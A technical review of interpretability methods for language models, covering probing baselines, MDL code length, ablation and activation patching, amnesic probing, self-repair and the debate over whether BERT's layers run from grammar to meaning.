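Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that researchers should hold a probe back. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a tag $T$ and an activation vector $R$, which is the amount by which knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the tag:

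$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits. The network computes the vector $R$ from the sentence $S$ by a fixed procedure, which cannot add information about the tag $T$, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same vector, so some function, however complicated, could recover the sentence from its vector. Therefore $I(T;S) \le I(T;R)$, and the two quantities must be equal.

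Pimentel and colleagues argue that, if "information" means mutual information, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the text does. This holds whenever different inputs produce different vectors, so it also applies to networks with random weights. In this sense, asking which layer contains parts of speech is pointless, because every layer contains the same amount of information about them. A weak probe merely underestimates that amount, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds linguistic structure.

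They also object to control tasks. The ideal probe for random tags is a lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training data and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise badly, even though knowing words is part of knowing a language. The random tags also remove ambiguity, because each word keeps the same tag throughout, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text.

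Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, whose word vectors ignore context, in 11 languages. For English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.64 bits when the probe had only the word's identity, to 0.39 with fastText and to 0.23 with BERT. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the languages. In Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits, which should be impossible under the theory. The researchers attribute the negative results to the difficulty of training a good probe on limited data. That explanation implies that real probes depend on how easy the information is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues call for a precise definition of ease of extraction.

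Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the mathematics but think mutual information is the wrong thing to measure. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, because mutual information doesn't depend on how hard the document is to decrypt. They instead measure usable information, which counts only what a chosen family of functions, such as linear classifiers, can extract. A network can increase usable information by rearranging what is already in the sentence. On this view, a linear probe tests the hypothesis that the network stores a property in a form a linear classifier can read, and a high score supports that hypothesis.

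### Counting the bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures ease of extraction in bits. In its setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the tags and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. If a probe known to both gives the correct tag a probability of $p$, transmitting that tag takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 bits at $p = 0.99$. But the receiver does not start with the trained probe, so the total must include the bits needed to convey it.

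The simpler of their two methods, the online code, does this in stages. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the tags without a probe, at $\log_2 45$, or about 5.5 bits each. Both sides then train the same probe on those tags and use it to encode the next block. They retrain it on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the data each time. For $K$ possible tags and blocks $B_1, \dots, B_S$, the total is

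$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K - \sum_{s=2}^{S} \, \sum_{j \in B_s} \log_2 q_{s-1}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

where $|B_1|$ is the number of tags in the first block, $x_j$ is the activation vector of word $j$, $y_j$ is its tag, and $q_{s-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before $B_s$. If a simple rule links activations to tags, the probe learns it from little data and the later blocks are cheap. Random tags require the probe to learn word by word, and it makes expensive mistakes for much longer. The second method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights directly. It gave the same ranking of layers.

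Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using a probe with two hidden layers. Online code lengths are in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones. A vector without context is enough to look up a word's random tag, but not to tell whether "drink" is a noun or a verb. Code length still distinguishes the two tasks, because the probe needs far more data to learn the random tags. On the real tags, layer 1 has a shorter code than layer 2, although selectivity ranks layer 2 higher. Code length is also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. The probe was more accurate on layer 1 with one seed and on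 layer 2 with another, but the two layers' code lengths stayed well apart.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that researchers who use code length must still choose a type of probe, because the length depends on what that type can learn easily. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends reporting both accuracy and the probe's complexity, because a researcher can game either one alone.

### Baselines to look for

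The simplest baseline uses no network and gives every word the tag it had most often in the training data. This shows how much of a probe's score could come from words having a usual class. Probes for other properties need an equivalent baseline. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Pythia-410M to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural, using sentences with one to four nouns of the opposite number between subject and verb. The probe reached 93% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for a classifier that saw only the last word before the verb and 66.9% for always guessing the more common answer. The last word is probably so informative because it is often one of the intervening nouns, whose number is always the opposite of the subject's in these sentences.

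Word embeddings alone are a stricter baseline for part of speech, because they also reflect a word's spelling or its typical neighbours and so help with rare words. A layer that beats them must have added something from the context. Failing to beat them proves less, since a layer may add information about ambiguous words while losing some about the rest. Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, avoids this problem by giving the probe the embedding $B$ as well as the layer's vector $\phi$, and subtracting the score it gets with zeros in place of $\phi$:

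$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi]) - \text{Perf}([B;0])$$

In ELMo, subtracting the embedding's score from each layer's score gives 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the embedding for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent loss at layer 2 was information that the embedding already had. In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, part-of-speech information from context also lasts into deeper layers than plain probing suggests.

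Probing an untrained network shows how much the architecture alone contributes. Voita and Titov randomised every weight above ELMo's word vectors and probed for part of speech. With the word vectors alone, the probe reached 91.3% accuracy and needed 462 kilobits to encode the labels. With the untrained first layer, it reached 95.7% and needed 294 kilobits, and with the trained first layer, it reached 97.8% and needed 192 kilobits. Random weights still mix neighbouring words into each vector, and that alone accounts for more than half of the bits the trained layer saved over the word vectors.

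That test kept the trained word vectors, so it isolates what the layers above them had learned. Méloux and colleagues randomised an entire BERT model, including the word vectors, and a probe could still predict the sentiment of film reviews with some success. They recommend a formal statistical test comparing trained networks with randomised ones, and suggest variants that randomise a single block or use a partly trained model.

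The most direct check for memorisation is to keep every occurrence of certain words out of the probe's training data and test only on those words. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists such splits among the standard controls for studies that claim to measure more than vocabulary. A probe that had only memorised words would do no better than chance. However, a probe could still use endings such as "-ing", so the embedding baseline should be tested on the same unseen words.

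Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, combines such comparisons into one scale. The floor is what simple inputs predict on their own, the ceiling is what the full input allows, and the result is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For the agreement probe in Pythia-410M, the share is (93 − 84.7) / (100 − 84.7), or about 54%, using the last word's 84.7% as the floor and 100% as the ceiling. Garg rechecked four well-known probing studies the same way. Probes that read a user's age, gender, education and income level from Llama-2-Chat had scored 94 to 98%, but a classifier that counted short word sequences in the conversation scored 92 to 98%. Probes for whether a statement is true had a larger advantage over a text-only classifier. After training on comparisons of numbers, they were 97% accurate on statements about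 Spanish translations, while the text-only classifier was at chance.

These baselines cannot show whether the network uses the information that the probe reads. To test that, researchers have to remove the information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compares networks trained on a task that required a property, such as verb tense or the number of the subject, with networks trained on a task that did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. In Pythia-410M, the selectivity of Wang and colleagues' agreement probe rose fastest around training step 300, while the model's accuracy on BLiMP's agreement pairs rose fastest around step 1,400. The two tests used different sentences, which may explain part of the delay.

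## Removing or swapping a component to see whether the network uses it

Removing a component from a network always means putting something else in its place, because the next layer needs a number in every position. The result depends heavily on the replacement.

### From zeros to a single direction

The crudest replacement is zero ablation, which sets a component's output to zero. Researchers have done this to attention heads, to whole token vectors in BERT and to single units that track grammatical number. But zero may be a very unusual value for the component. Suppose a head adds much the same vector to every token, whatever the sentence, and the later layers have adjusted to it during training. Zeroing the head removes this constant and makes the predictions worse, even though the head carried no information about the sentence. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over many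 sentences, which keeps the constant and removes only what varies. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried both methods while cutting a model down to the parts one task needs. With zero ablation, the model had to keep more components to perform well.

A component's average output can also be a value that no sentence produces. Resample ablation instead uses the component's output on another, randomly chosen sentence, which is a real output but may contradict the rest of the original sentence.

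Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measured how much the choice of replacement value matters. They distinguish two sources of damage: deletion, which is the loss of the information the component carried, and spoofing, which is the harm done when the replacement passes wrong or contradictory information to later layers. To limit spoofing, they searched for the constant that damaged the predictions least. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the next word should be "John". For the median head or MLP, the best constant did 33.0% as much damage as the mean, 17.7% as much as a resampled value and 11.1% as much as zero. So for a typical component, at least two thirds of the damage done by each of these other replacements came from the replacement value.

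Activation patching reduces this problem by taking the replacement from a minimal pair. The researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and stores, say, the residual stream at "keys" after layer 6. They then run it on "The key to the cabinet", insert the stored vector at "key" and let the later layers finish. Researchers usually measure the change in the logit difference, the gap between the scores for "are" and "is" before the model converts them to probabilities. Since the two sentences differ in one word, a switch from "is" to "are" must come from the difference between "keys" and "key". Repeating the swap for every layer and token shows where that difference matters. Li and Janson found that patching ranked components much as their best constants did (a rank correlation of 0.907) but agreed less with zero ablation (0.590). They also point out that suitable pairs are hard to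 construct for some tasks.

All these methods replace a component's whole output. To remove grammatical number and leave the rest of a noun's vector alone, a researcher can delete one direction. For a vector $h$ and a direction $u$ of length 1,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

where $h \cdot u$ measures how far $h$ extends along $u$. Take $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a plural noun at $h = (2, 1)$. Then $h \cdot u = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, and $h' = (2, 1) - (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to $u$. A singular noun at $(0.2, -1.4)$ extends $-1$ along $u$ and also ends up at $(0.8, -0.6)$, so nothing can now tell the two apart. (Real nouns would differ in other directions too.) The researcher can also swap the values along $u$ instead of deleting them. The plural noun has 2 where the singular has $-1$, so subtracting $3u$ from $(2, 1)$ gives $(0.2, -1.4)$, the singular noun.

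### Amnesic probing

Part of speech has a dozen or more classes and needs many directions, which nobody knows in advance. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used probes to find them. They trained linear classifiers to predict a property from BERT-base's final vectors, which have 768 coordinates, and projected out every direction those classifiers relied on. New classifiers could usually still predict the property to some extent, so they repeated the process, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), until a new classifier's accuracy was within one point of that from always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors to BERT's output layer, which predicts the word at each position. In the first experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and it predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal.

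The experiment had two controls. One removed the same number of random directions, and the other appended the correct label to each altered vector and retrained the output layer. If word prediction then recovered, the missing label was enough to explain the damage. All scores here are percentages.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal | Words right with labels restored |
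|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Removing the 12-tag parts of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while the random control lowered it by fewer than 5. A probe could read phrase boundaries with 83 to 85% accuracy, yet removing them improved word prediction very slightly. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was below 0.1 in absolute value (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship,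 and the number of directions removed varied greatly. The two phrase-boundary results are therefore better evidence that a network can hold readable information without using it at that point.

BERT learned by predicting hidden words, so the researchers repeated the experiment with each word masked. Removing the 12-tag part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while the random control cut it only to 54.6%. After the removal, BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and", and "say" in place of "of". Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. Accuracy on nouns probably fell less because knowing that a gap needs a noun still leaves thousands of candidates, compared with only a few for a determiner.

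The most important layer also depended on whether words were masked. When words were visible, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11, where it lowered performance by 41 points, although probes could detect this information at every layer. When words were masked, the model was most sensitive to the removal around layer 3 and at layer 12.

### General damage that looks specific

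Removing 585 directions from a 768-dimensional vector could damage almost any information it holds. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the visible-word experiment and compared INLP with two methods that remove far fewer directions. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average vector of all other words to the average vector of that class. LEACE removes equally few directions and is proven to leave no linear information about the property. The table gives word prediction after removal, in per cent, with the random control in brackets.

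| Method | Dependency relation | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP and 45 tags, random removal did more harm than removing part of speech, so the original result did not replicate. The gentler methods still support the claim that BERT uses part of speech, but the drop was 23 to 29 points, compared with the 82 that Elazar and colleagues found.

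The random control is also flawed because it can remove much more or much less of the vector than the method it is compared with. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the similarity between the original and altered vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the masked version with 45 tags, similarity was 0.47 after INLP and −0.03 after its random control. INLP's directions overlap, so removing the same number of random directions destroys far more of the vector. For mean projection, the random control removed less, with a similarity of 0.97 compared with 0.78 after the real removal. A single random direction carries on average only 1/768 of a vector's squared length, while a direction between class averages may carry much more, so the random control was an easy test for mean projection to pass. Restoring the labels gave better evidence, since it brought word prediction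 back to 96.8%, although labels also help a little when nothing has been removed.

Deleting a property may be less informative than changing it to another value. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) intervened on grammatical number in BERT and used separate probes to measure how completely it had changed and how well a nearby noun's number had survived. INLP, which deletes the property, scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for preserving the other noun's number. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers to push the vector to the opposite number, scored 1.00 and 0.72. Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion does badly because no English noun has its number "nullified". "Boy" has the plural "boys", but no sentence shows how BERT would represent a "boy" without number, and the probes weren't trained on one either. *Language Models as Models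 of Language* (2024) describes an AlterRep experiment suggesting that BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses to get agreement right.

### Other components make up the loss

An ablation can also understate how much the network uses a component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. The same happened in models trained without dropout, so training with parts of the network disabled can't be the whole explanation.

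Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing else changes, ablating the head should lower the logit by that amount, and any shortfall is self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

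Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so ablation improved the prediction.

Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the way a transformer rescales its final vector. Before comparing the vector with its list of tokens, the model divides it by a measure of its size. A head that supports the right answer usually points roughly the same way as the rest of the vector. Removing the head therefore usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining evidence has more effect. Rushing and Nanda checked this on one head of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The vector shrank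 on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation.

A small drop after an ablation is weak evidence that the component does nothing, because other components may compensate for its loss. A drop much smaller than the component's direct effect is a sign of compensation. Researchers can then ablate several suspected components together, or use adversarial ablation, which searches for the most harmful combination to remove.

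### Sufficient is not the same as necessary

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary, while patching tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads can carry the subject's number to the verb, ablating one changes nothing, but patching in its value from a plural sentence makes the verb in a singular sentence plural. If the model needs both heads, ablating one breaks agreement, but patching one alone has no effect. A researcher who ran only ablation would therefore miss the head's role in the first case, and one who ran only patching would miss it in the second.

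*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls for four results together: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples.

### Right answers by an unused route

A swap can succeed because it puts the network in a state that no sentence would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1, and a researcher replaces the first coordinate of (0, 1) with that of (1, 0). Both points are on the disc's edge, but the result, (1, 1), is 1.41 from the centre, which is outside the disc. They also find such shifts when they apply three common methods to real language models. A shift is harmless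 if later weights ignore it, but misleading if it activates a pathway that normal text leaves inactive.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a small example of a swap that changes the output without changing the component the network normally uses. The network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$, which equals $x$. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output, because $h_1$ has a weight of 0 and $h_2$ is always 0. An input of 1 gives the hidden values (1, 0, 1). Swapping in the value from an input of 5 along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$ splits the difference of 4 in $h_1$ equally between the two, so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the swap appears to have found where the network keeps its input, even though $h_3$ never changed.

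Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the "Mary and John" sentences. The task requires information about which name came first, and they trained a direction to carry it with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until swapping along it produces the other sentence's answer. In the MLP of layer 8, swapping along the trained direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, whereas patching the whole MLP strengthened the preference by 8%. At least three quarters of the input dimensions of the MLP's output matrix have no effect on its output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, the effect shrank to 13.5%. A trained direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. It removed 140.7% of the preference, reversing it on average, and 127.5% after the equivalent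 trimming.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They applied the trimming test to $h_3$ in the small network, the direction everyone accepts as genuine. After trimming, swapping along $h_3$ moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject it too. But this happens only if the trimmed vector is left short. Rescaling it to length 1, as the swapping formula requires, gives an output of 5 for both $h_3$ and the misleading diagonal, so the small network can't settle whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues also note that the network's labels are artificial, because rotating the hidden values makes the two directions trade roles.

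The objections about GPT-2 are stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find anything. If the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, that would count as removing half the preference, even though the answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so three components with this much influence would together flip the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, for training and testing each direction on the same single pair of facts.

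Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, investigated the dispute by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, and switching them off showed which swaps depended on them. DAS often found these pathways. The table covers subject-verb agreement and the three kinds of pathway that drive individual neurons outside their normal range.

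| Model | Share of successful DAS swaps that relied mainly on a planted pathway |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47–76% |

If a swap's effect disappears when the model is rerun with later neurons held within the range they show on normal sentences with the same answer, the effect depended on abnormal activity. This test worked better than measuring how far the swapped vector lay from natural vectors, which did not expose such cases reliably.

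In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful swaps depended heavily on out-of-range neurons, across whole-vector patches, average differences and ordinary DAS. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successful agreement swaps looked suspicious when they barred DAS from the most obvious directions. However, the check misses most pathways that keep every neuron in its normal range and make only the combination unusual. It caught at most 2.6% of the planted pathways of this kind. Makelov and colleagues were thus right that a trained direction will exploit an unused route if one is available, but there is little sign so far that ordinary patching does so in real models.

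### The least an experiment should include

To test whether a certain head carries the subject's number to the verb, a researcher should compare the effect of ablating it with the effect of ablating other heads from the same layer, using several random choices of head. When the test removes directions instead of heads, the control should move the vectors as far as the real removal does, since two sets with the same number of directions can differ enormously in effect.

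The experiment also needs a second task that ablating the head should not affect. Liu and Chen's other task, choosing "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that", would work because it also depends on the subject, but on its gender instead of its number. If performance collapses on both tasks, the head does something more general or the ablation has damaged the model.

The final measurement should use sentences that were not used to choose the head or train the direction. For agreement, these sentences need new subjects and new phrases between subject and verb, not just new combinations of the same few nouns. Makelov and colleagues changed the names, objects, places and sentence templates between training and testing, and found that DAS could overfit when trained on only a few names.

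## Whether layers run from grammar to meaning

The best-known layer map of a language network puts part of speech in BERT's early layers, followed by parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. Tenney and colleagues pointed out that engineers used to chain separate programs in much the same order, with each finishing before the next could start. A tagger passed its output to a parser, which passed its trees to a program that worked out who did what to whom.

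The claim that layers run from grammar to meaning has two readings. The weaker is that, averaged over many sentences, probes can detect grammar at lower layers than meaning. The stronger is that the lower layers work out the grammar and the upper layers use the results to build the meaning, as in a traditional language-processing pipeline. Expected layers and centres of gravity are averages, so they can support only the weaker reading.

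Tenney and colleagues themselves found sentences that a strict sequence of stages could not explain. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the entity probe first labelled "toronto" as a place. It switched to an organisation, the team, only after the role probe had labelled "toronto" as the one that got smoked. Roles come after entities in the overall layer order, but here the role helped to determine the entity type.

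### A Dutch model and a multilingual one

de Vries and colleagues repeated four of the tasks (tagging, dependencies, named entities and coreference) on BERTje, a Dutch BERT, and on multilingual BERT. They found roughly the same order as in English. For tagging and dependencies they used two collections, one from Wikipedia and one from newspapers. The mixing weights hardly differed between the two, so the genre of the text seems to matter little.

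The choice of model matters more. Both networks have 12 layers, but the weights peaked earlier in the multilingual one on every task. De Vries and colleagues suggest that a model with a vocabulary for 104 languages has to start turning its generalisations back into particular word pieces sooner. "Early" is also relative, since scores and weights for part of speech were highest in layers 5 to 9.

Some words lost their correct tag and regained it at a later layer. In one test sentence, multilingual BERT's probes tagged the Dutch conjunction "maar" ("but") as an adverb on layers 3 to 7 and correctly on all other layers. BERTje's probes made the same mistake on layers 4, 5 and 10. They also tagged the adjective "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") as a proper noun on five of the layers from 4 to 9 and on no others. De Vries and colleagues think BERTje may have grouped that word by its meaning, which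 is close to that of a name. Each layer has its own probe, so some of these reversals may come from the probes and not from the network. But there was also a trend across the hard words, as the probes confused nouns with adjectives more often after layer 6 than before it, and verbs with determiners less often. If tagging were the first step in a chain, the network would settle each tag once and pass it on.

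### Longer examples need more layers

A dependency often joins neighbouring words, while two mentions of the same person may be far apart. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) asked whether such differences in distance, rather than the kind of task, produce the order of tasks across layers. They defined context length as the distance from the first to the last token that a label concerns, and computed expected layers in BERT-base for examples with different context lengths. When they included examples with longer contexts, the expected layer rose for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations between nouns.

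This can reverse the order of two tasks. The numbers in this table are invented, on the assumption that context improves the probe's score equally at both lengths.

| Invented task | Expected layer, 3–5 tokens | Expected layer, 9 or more tokens | Share of short examples | Expected layer overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 4 | 6 | 90% | 4.2 |
| Dependencies | 3 | 5 | 30% | 4.4 |

Dependencies come one layer earlier than entities at either length, and come later overall only because more of their examples are long. Slobodkin and colleagues showed the same reversal with real expected layers. Dependencies came before entities within every range of lengths, but dependencies spanning nine tokens or more came after entities spanning three to five.

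The remedy is to compare two tasks at the same lengths:

$$\text{adjusted difference} = \sum_c \big(E_2(c) - E_1(c)\big)\, p_1(c)$$

Here $E_1(c)$ and $E_2(c)$ are the expected layers of the two tasks at context length $c$, and $p_1(c)$ is the share of the first task's examples with that length. With entities as the first task, the invented table gives an adjusted difference of −1 layer, compared with +0.2 before the adjustment. In BERT, the adjustment changed the gap between one pair of tasks by 1.24 layers, making it more than 50 times as large, and shrank another gap by 0.73 layers, or 86%. It also reversed the order of the tasks in some pairs.

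Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 different rankings of seven tasks by choosing a suitable mix of lengths for each task. Seven tasks have 5,040 possible rankings, so even extreme mixes cannot produce about 96% of them, and the order is far from arbitrary. Part of speech was not among the seven tasks, so the study does not challenge its early place. The reversal does affect entities and dependencies, whose order was already uncertain. Tenney and colleagues list parsing before entities, while de Vries and colleagues, summarising the same work, put entities first.

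Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) objected more broadly in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* They re-examined the probes of Tenney and colleagues and a similar 2019 study that had placed surface features in BERT's bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. They concluded that neither conclusively supported such a separation. Their own probe, GridLoc, takes account of a token's position as well as the layer. Comparing its results across training rounds and random seeds, they found regularities stronger than those tied to depth. They still thought BERT's structure had a linguistic basis, but doubted that layers alone were the right way to describe it.

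### Tokens that behave like magnets

Penn returned to the question four years later with a method that uses no probe, and this time the result favoured the map. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) compare the directions of token vectors with their lengths. They take one token's vector $u$ at some layer and measure its cosine similarity to the vector $v$ of every token in the text (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). Then they fit a straight line that predicts length from similarity:

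$$\lVert v \rVert \approx a + b \cos(u, v)$$

The magnet strength of $u$ is the $R^2$ of this fit, the share of the variation in length that the line explains, with the sign of the slope $b$. The strength is negative, and $u$ is a "repelling" magnet, if tokens that point the same way as $u$ are short; $u$ is an "attracting" magnet if they are long.

These invented values for "The keys to the cabinet" take the first "The" as $u$.

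| Token | The | keys | to | the | cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "The" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Length | 3 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 10 |

The slope is negative and $R^2$ is 0.78, so "The" has a strength of −0.78. Strengths of 0.7 to 0.8 in either direction were common in all five models that Liu and colleagues tested: BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B.

Liu and colleagues applied the measure to 100 English paragraphs of about 200 words each, and labelled every word as a content word (such as a noun or verb) or a function word (such as "the" or "and"). In the early layers, the correlation between magnet strength and word type reached 0.8, with function words on the repelling side. The correlation declined in later layers in all five models. A decoder's early tokens hold no information about later ones, so for the four decoders they gave the model each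 paragraph twice and measured only the second copy. This text is unusual because the model can predict almost every word of the second copy from the first.

"Repelling" describes a correlation, and the measurement does not show that "the" shortens the vectors around it. If function words simply have short vectors that point in similar directions, they will all count as repelling magnets. Liu and colleagues do not test whether magnet strength separates the two types of word better than vector length alone, and they offer no firm explanation of why magnets arise. The pattern is also less regular in the upper layers than in the bottom ones. Gemma's magnets change polarity several times, and Qwen's do not settle on one polarity at the end.

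To test whether the magnets affect accuracy, they fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each of three tasks, including part-of-speech tagging and deciding whether a text is positive or negative. They replaced strong repelling vectors ($R^2$ above 0.5) with zeros at layers 1 to 3, and strong attracting ones at layers 10 to 12. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of random tokens. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

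| Layer | Magnets removed | Tagging, random tokens | Tagging, magnets | Sentiment, random tokens | Sentiment, magnets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repelling | 74.0 | 6.8 | 77.9 | 61.1 |
| 2 | Repelling | 78.5 | 11.3 | 83.8 | 80.8 |
| 3 | Repelling | 85.8 | 42.7 | 89.6 | 81.8 |
| 10 | Attracting | 94.9 | 94.9 | 91.7 | 85.1 |
| 11 | Attracting | 94.9 | 94.9 | 91.0 | 76.3 |
| 12 | Attracting | 92.9 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 69.6 |

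Removing early magnets ruins tagging but harms sentiment detection less, while removing late ones harms sentiment detection and barely affects tagging. Liu and colleagues conclude that early magnets are crucial for syntax in BERT and late ones are important for meaning. The results are striking, but there are several reasons to interpret them more cautiously.

Deleting vectors affects tagging more directly than sentiment classification, because a tagger is scored on every word, including the deleted ones, while a sentiment classifier gives one answer per text and can still get it right without every "the". This cannot be the whole explanation, because the random control also deletes words that count towards the score. For deleted words alone to bring the tagging score down to 6.8%, the experiment would have to delete at least 93% of the text, and deleting that much at random could hardly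 leave a score of 74.0%. The tagger must therefore also have mislabelled words that were left in place. Tagging may really depend on the function words around a noun or verb, or zeroing so many similar vectors at once may put the later layers in a state that never occurs with normal text, which is a known risk of using zeros. Sentiment classification also suffers at layer 1, where its score of 61.1% is not far above the 50% or so expected from guessing.

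The reported accuracies of the undamaged models do not fit the table. Liu and colleagues give 91.5% for tagging and 94.9% for sentiment, but the table shows tagging at 94.9% after removals at layers 10 and 11, above its supposed baseline. The two figures are probably swapped. If so, the removals at those layers left tagging accuracy unchanged to four digits, whether the deleted tokens were magnets or random ones. Deleting a word's vector so close to the output should cause at least a few tagging errors. A likely explanation is that the tagging model had no strong magnets at layers 10 and 11, so nothing was deleted in either condition. In that case, only the layer 12 results show whether late magnets matter for tagging. Removing magnets there lowered accuracy by nearly 5 points, compared with 2 for random tokens.

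BERT classifiers usually take their answer from the final vector of one special token at the start of the text. If the sentiment classifier did this, zeroing the other tokens' vectors at layer 12, the last layer, could not change its answer. The drop to 69.6% at that layer would then mean that the special token was often among the magnets.

The experiment deletes only repelling tokens in the early layers and only attracting tokens in the late ones, so any difference between the layers could also come from the kind of token deleted. Showing that layer 1 in particular matters for syntax would require deleting the same function words at layer 11 too.

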